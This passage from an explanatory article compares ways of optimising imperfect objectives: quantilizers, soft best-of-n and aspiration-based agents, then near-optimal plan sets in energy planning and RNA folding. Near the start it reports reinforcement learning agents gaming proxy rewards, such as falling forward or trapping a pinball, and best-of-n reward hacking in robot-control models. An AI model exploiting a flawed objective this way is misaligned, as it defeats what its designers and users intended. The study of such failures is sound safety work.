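| Hopper | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, with a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

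The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning in all three games. The reinforcement learning agents, which were trained to maximise the proxy, found tricks such as leaning forward until they fell over or bouncing a ball between two bumpers indefinitely. But Hopper was the only game in which the quantilizers clearly beat imitation, so Carey overstates the results by writing in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

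The theory did not predict where quantilizers would do well. Its guarantee requires that hidden effects are never benefits. Only Video Pinball met that condition, and quantilizers did not beat imitation there. This may be partly due to a shortage of data. The top 1% of recorded games is only about four games in Video Pinball, compared with 38 in Hopper, and a network trained on so few examples may imitate them badly.

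### Soft optimisation

"Soft optimisation" methods pursue a goal without pushing it to an extreme. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen proposes replacing a hand-chosen q with one set from a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how wrong a learned proxy is likely to be on new cases. The agent would then optimise more strongly when the proxy is more reliable and hold back in unfamiliar situations. The method needs a bound tight enough to be useful, and one sceptic doubted that such bounds exist.

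Most of the recent work on this kind of sampling in language models concerns soft best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that as n grows, the method approaches the distribution with the highest average score for its KL divergence from the base distribution. A quantilizer has the highest average score for a given limit on how many times more likely any option can become than under the base distribution, so the two methods are optimal under different measures of optimisation pressure.

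Soft best-of-n has a cap too. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and λ sets how strongly the method favours high scores, no answer becomes more likely by a factor greater than

$$\frac{n\,e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+n-1}.$$

With λ = 2, the factor stays below 7.4 however many answers the model writes. With λ = 9, which worked well in the earlier example, it is about 99 at n = 100, so softening the choice adds almost no protection against a rare, very harmful answer. Khalaf and colleagues found that soft best-of-n stayed near its peak in their tests, but they measured average reward, not this risk.

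*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that best-of-n also increasingly favours overrated options when used with models that control robots. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n but penalises uncertain scores, as some developers do in training. This penalty could remove a harmful answer from the top of the ranking, which a quantilizer cannot do, but only if the answer's score is uncertain.

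Quantilizers remain mostly theoretical. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on an online forum about AI and rationality, describes them as more of a tool for exploring the problem than a practical design. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem and preferred AI systems with diminishing returns on what they want, which avoid large gambles while still maximising expected value.

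### Aspiration-based agents

Other researchers use targets, as Simon did, and add an explicit rule for choosing among the acceptable options. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent whose user sets acceptable ranges for several measures. The agent looks for behaviours whose expected totals fall within those ranges, then chooses among them using separate performance and safety criteria. It never combines the measures into a single score to maximise.

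For example, a user might ask a robot to deliver an average of 40 to 50 parcels a day, using 5 to 8 units of energy. Many schedules would qualify, and the robot could choose the one that disturbs pedestrians least. One proponent of these designs argues that choosing by explicit safety criteria is better than choosing at random. Such criteria can protect against harms that someone has listed, but a quantilizer's bound also covers unlisted harms if actions drawn from the reference distribution rarely cause them.

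Because the target applies to an average, an extreme plan can meet it. A robot that delivered nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and 45,000 parcels on the other day would also average 45 a day. The safety criteria have to exclude such plans, and if they are incomplete, the agent has the same weakness as any satisficer.

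## Energy planning and RNA folding with many near-optimal solutions

A quantilizer picks at random from the high-scoring options because nobody can specify which ones are harmful. Energy planners also doubt whether their lowest-cost plans are acceptable, but they can show plans to the people who will live with them. Many therefore compute a varied set of plans that cost only slightly more than the cheapest. Biologists who predict how RNA molecules fold also compute near-optimal solutions, and they can often measure how much the extra solutions help by checking them against known structures.

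### Why planners distrust the cheapest plan

An energy system optimisation model calculates how many wind farms, power stations, batteries and power lines to build so that supply meets demand at the lowest total cost. Most of these models are linear programs, in which the cost and the constraints are linear functions of the quantities chosen. A computer can find the exact minimum of a linear program.

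The prices in the model are uncertain, especially decades ahead. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters, 2025) cites estimates of €455 to €5,317 per kilowatt for the equipment that makes ammonia from hydrogen. Surprises are also likely somewhere in a large model. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) calculates that among 250 independent, normally distributed inputs, there is about an even chance that at least one turns out more than three standard deviations from its average. Around 2000, energy models largely left out solar panels, which are now central to planning.

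The model omits some of what people want. Kchaou and colleagues mention a solar farm in Nevada that local communities opposed and wind projects in Spain that faced legal disputes. A model that leaves out public acceptance has a misspecified objective, and trying different prices will not reveal the omission.

A linear program also tends to produce extreme plans, because its optimum lies at a corner of the set of possible plans. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Willis and Petraglia, 1987) illustrates this with George Stigler's 1945 problem of choosing from 77 foods the cheapest diet that meets nine nutritional requirements. The exact solution uses only wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, dried navy beans and beef liver. Since many of the foods have similar nutrients and prices, Willis and Petraglia expect more varied diets to cost nearly the same.

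### Two technologies and 5% slack

The near-optimal set contains every feasible plan that costs at most a chosen percentage more than the cheapest. If X is the set of feasible plans, f(x) is the cost of plan x, x\* is the cheapest plan and s is the permitted extra cost, or slack, the near-optimal set is

$$W = \{x \in X : f(x) \le (1+s)\,f(x^*)\}.$$

Suppose a country needs 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of wind power a year. Onshore wind costs €50 per megawatt-hour and offshore wind costs €54. The cheapest plan is entirely onshore and costs €5 billion a year. With 5% slack, a plan can cost up to €5.25 billion, which allows up to 62.5 TWh of offshore wind. The last column adds €5 per megawatt-hour of onshore wind for local opposition to the turbines, a cost that the model leaves out.

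| Onshore (TWh) | Offshore (TWh) | Modelled cost (€ billion) | Above the minimum | Cost including opposition (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5.00 | 0% | 5.50 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.20 | 4% | 5.45 |
| 37.5 | 62.5 | 5.25 | 5% | 5.44 |
| 0 | 100 | 5.40 | 8% | 5.40 |

The modelled cost varies by only 5% across the set, while the onshore share varies from 37.5% to 100%. If local opposition matters this much, the plan with the lowest modelled cost has the highest actual cost, and the plan at the 5% limit has less than half the regret. If opposition doesn't matter, choosing the plan at the 5% limit costs an extra €250 million a year.

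### Searching for plans that differ

In 1982, Brill and colleagues published a method for public planning problems whose aims were hard to write down. They called it "hop, skip and jump", and the general approach became known as modelling to generate alternatives. Joseph DeCarolis proposed using it for energy in 2011. In *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (2016), DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues describe their study of American electricity and cars as the first published application of the approach to an energy system optimisation model.

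The method turns the cost from an objective into a constraint:

1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Add the slack to its cost, and require every later plan to stay within that limit.
3. Search for the plan that makes the least use of everything the earlier plans used.
4. Repeat step 3, adding each new plan to the earlier ones, until the plans stop changing much.

In the wind example, the second search minimises onshore wind and returns the plan with 37.5 TWh onshore. Between them, the two plans now use both technologies, whose combined supply is always 100 TWh, so the search cannot reduce it any further.

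Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, instead minimise and maximise each technology in turn, which shows the least and most of it that a near-optimal plan can contain. Dubois and Ernst (2021), in *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*, concentrate on the minimums, because every near-optimal plan must include at least those amounts. In the wind example, people who accept the 5% limit can agree to build 37.5 TWh of onshore wind even if they disagree about everything else. But with several technologies, a plan usually cannot keep all of them at their minimums at once, because together they would supply too little power.

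### Mapping the whole set

All these searches return plans at the edge of the near-optimal set, and such plans usually push some technology to an extreme. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues, 2021) also maps the inside of the set. The method starts with the plans that minimise and maximise each technology, and computes the smallest shape without dents that contains them. It then searches outwards from each face of the shape, and enlarges the shape to include any near-optimal plan it finds beyond that face. It stops when the shape's volume levels off.

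The model is linear, so any weighted average of near-optimal plans is also near-optimal. Every plan inside the shape is therefore acceptable on cost, and the program can sample these plans evenly without solving the model again. Pedersen and colleagues sampled 500,000 plans for the European electricity system. Some cost slightly more than the optimum but used less land, took less time to build or shared investment more equally between countries.

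The method has two main limits. Computing the shape was impractical with more than ten variables, even on a computer with 64 processor cores, and a detailed model has about a hundred investment variables. Pedersen and colleagues therefore mapped only totals, such as wind capacity across Europe. The averaging argument also fails for yes-or-no decisions, since averaging a plan that includes a nuclear plant with one that doesn't gives half a plant, which engineers may not be able to build.

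### How far Britain departed from the optimum

*Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) compares a model's least-cost transition with what happened to Britain's electricity system between 1990 and 2014. The model used historical demand and, where records existed, historical prices. The real transition cost 16% more than the optimum with future costs discounted at 3.5% a year, and 12% more at 8%. Varying the costs, demand and technical data in 500 further runs for each discount rate gave an excess of 13% to 23% at the lower rate and 9% to 17% at the higher one, so errors in the data do not explain the gap.

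Some of the gap comes from hindsight. The model's inputs included the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after 2008, so its plan had fewer gas-fired power stations than Britain built and more coal and nuclear ones. Some of the extra cost paid for aims that the model left out. Regulators had encouraged gas partly to bring new companies into the market, and later governments supported renewable power to limit climate change. The study does not separate these causes, so the 9–23% does not show how much extra cost was worth paying.

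Trutnevyte also generated 500 near-optimal scenarios at each discount rate. The capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and imports each varied between scenarios by 10 to 40 gigawatts. The range of scenario costs included the cost of the real transition, but this is weak evidence for the method because Trutnevyte set the slack to the largest excess found in the earlier runs, which a planner in 1990 could not have done. Even with the right slack, Trutnevyte writes, it would take "sheer luck" for one sampled scenario to match the real transition. The lowest and highest amounts of each technology across the scenarios are more useful than any single scenario.

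### How wide the near-optimal set is

Studies of Europe's future power system find that very different plans cost about the same. Schlachtberger, Brown and Schäfer (2018), in *Cost optimal scenarios of a future highly renewable European electricity system*, modelled 30 countries and found that planners could often replace onshore wind with offshore wind without raising the total cost significantly. Neumann and Brown report that letting the cost rise even 0.5% above the minimum allows a large range of investments in a fully renewable system. *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021) also accounts for uncertain prices. It uses more than 50,000 optimisations and a fast statistical approximation of the model to find investment ranges that stay within the cost limit whatever the prices turn out to be.

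Kchaou and colleagues studied ways to make hydrogen in Morocco and send it to Belgium. A design could leave out any one of solar power, wind power or storage and still cost within 10% of the minimum, though it needed at least one source of power because the modelled site had no grid connection. Leaving out one technology changed which others worked best. Near-optimal designs with little wind tended to combine solar power and storage and to ship the hydrogen as methanol. Those with little storage relied on wind and shipped it as ammonia or methane.

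Near-optimal solutions can also help when the model's physics is only approximate. Operators of power networks decide which lines to switch on or off, but the full equations for alternating current are too slow to solve with so many yes-or-no choices, so operators often use a simplified linear model. Crozier (2025), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness*, tested 13 networks for which the simplified model's optimum was unworkable under the full equations. Searching for alternatives in the simplified model produced a workable solution for all 13. The number and quality of the solutions depended heavily on the method used to make them differ.

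In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) used people's aims to guide the search for energy plans. They interviewed eleven stakeholders at Ruhr University Bochum, a German campus that uses as much energy as about 12,000 households, to find out what each wanted from a decarbonised energy supply. They then searched for plans that differed in those respects, which produced 691 plans, and ranked them by each stakeholder's preferences. The rankings showed where the stakeholders agreed and conflicted, and what range of each technology they would accept.

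### RNA folding

An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of base, written A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself, and bases that meet can pair, mostly G with C and A with U. A secondary structure is a list of which bases are paired. Programs predict it by searching for the structure with the lowest free energy, a measure of stability that they calculate by adding up contributions from small parts of the fold. Low energy is a proxy for the true objective, finding the structure the molecule really has.

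One RNA molecule in the bacterium *E. coli*, with 1,542 bases, has an estimated 4 × 10³⁹³ possible structures. A program can still find the exact structure with the lowest modelled energy, because it builds the best fold of a long stretch from the best folds of shorter ones. But the energy values come from imprecise measurements, and conditions inside a cell may favour a structure that the model does not rank first.

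Zuker (1989), in *On Finding All Suboptimal Foldings of an RNA Molecule*, reported that one RNA molecule had a fold within 5% of the minimum energy but with no base pair in common with the optimal fold. Zuker's program finds every base pair that can occur in a fold within a chosen margin of the minimum, and computes the best fold containing each one. It does not list every fold within the margin. For a molecule of 413 bases, the program gave 3,140 folds within 10% of the minimum energy. Most differed only trivially, and requiring a minimum difference between folds left 96.

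*Complete Suboptimal Folding of RNA and the Stability of Secondary Structures* (Wuchty, Fontana and colleagues, 1999) describes a program that lists every fold within a given margin of the minimum energy. It builds folds piece by piece and discards a partial fold once even its best completion would exceed the margin. For two small *E. coli* molecules, it found 5 and 73 folds within 10% of the minimum. Zuker's method would have found 2 and 17 of these.

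They also tried a cruder objective that only counts base pairs. For the molecule with 5 near-optimal folds, 149,126 structures tied for the largest number of pairs. An exact search could not distinguish between them, whereas the energy model reduced the choice to a handful. Improving the objective helped far more here than a better search could have.

### How much better the other folds are

In 1999, its developers tested a later version of the folding program on known structures. For stretches of fewer than 700 bases, the minimum-energy fold contained 73% of the known base pairs on average. The best fold in a set of 750 contained 86%, but identifying that fold required comparing the set with the known structure.

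Zuker reported even higher figures, because he counted a known helix (a run of neighbouring pairs) as found if it appeared in any of the folds. The folds within 10% of the minimum energy together contained 96% of the known helices in 141 transfer RNAs and 88% of those in 67 molecules of 5S RNA, another small type. A large enough collection of folds could score well on this measure by including almost every possible helix.

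Doshi, Cannone and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of the suitability of free-energy minimization using nearest-neighbor energy parameters*, also counted how many predicted base pairs were wrong. They folded 496 long ribosomal RNAs and kept up to 750 structures for each, all within 5% of the minimum free energy. The minimum-energy structure contained 41% of the known pairs on average, and the full set together contained 71%. But the number of different wrong pairs rose from about 142,000 to 2.4 million. Of the different pairs predicted, 37% were correct in the minimum-energy structures and only 5% in the full sets.

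Energy was little help in telling good folds from bad ones. In the two molecules that Doshi and colleagues examined closely, very different folds had energies about as close together as very similar folds did. Choosing among near-optimal folds therefore requires other evidence. *RNAspa* (2007) looks for similar folds among the near-optimal folds of several related molecules, since related molecules usually keep the same structure. A biologist could also choose the fold that agrees best with the rest of the set, as minimum Bayes risk decoding does for translations.

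### Whether many near-optimal solutions beat one optimum

Producing a near-optimal set still requires exact optimisation. The margin is measured from the minimum cost, so planners have to find that minimum first, and the hop, skip and jump method finds each new plan by solving another optimisation problem exactly. If the minimum is too hard to compute, a lower bound will do. A planner who can prove that no plan costs less than €4.9 billion knows that any plan costing up to €5.145 billion is within 5% of the cheapest. The argument for near-optimal sets is that planners should not adopt the optimum automatically, but they still need to compute it or a lower bound on it.

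Planners often choose the slack arbitrarily. The energy studies above use values from 0.5% to 23%, and Trutnevyte cites interviews in Switzerland in which people said they would accept 30% higher costs for aims such as energy independence. The slack has to cover both errors in the prices and the value of aims missing from the objective. Planners can deal with price errors separately by repeating the calculation with different prices. If offshore wind in the earlier example became 10% cheaper, the all-offshore plan would become the optimum, but the all-onshore plan would cost only 2.9% more. Every plan in the original set would therefore stay within 5% of the cheapest at either price. To value the missing aims, planners have to ask people what they would pay for them.

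A near-optimal set may also leave out what people want. When local opposition was included, the best wind plan was entirely offshore, but its modelled cost was 8% above the minimum, so a search limited to plans within 5% of the minimum would have missed it. In Doshi and colleagues' data, 29% of the known base pairs appeared in none of the near-optimal folds. A wider margin may help, but it also admits more bad solutions. Bergup and colleagues add that a search that varies only the technologies will match people's aims only by chance.

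Someone still has to choose among the near-optimal plans. Willis and Petraglia warn that too many options overload decision makers, and that a modeller who presents only a few may favour the ones they like. Ranking plans by people's stated preferences, as Bergup and colleagues do, makes the choice manageable but brings back an objective that may also be wrong. That objective is at least closer to what people want than cost alone, and separate rankings keep people's disagreements visible. Elder and colleagues argue that models cannot justifiably be used to tell society what to do, and that people should decide democratically how to balance competing goals.

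Near-optimal sets are most valuable when a second test can pick out the good solutions. Network operators can check each switching plan against the full equations, and biologists can compare folds across related molecules. Energy planners have no equally reliable test, so they depend on people's judgement of the alternatives. Doshi and colleagues found that 37% of the predicted pairs in the minimum-energy folds were correct, compared with 36% across all the folds in the near-optimal sets. Without a second test, picking a near-optimal fold at random would therefore have been about as accurate, on average, as finding the exact minimum.
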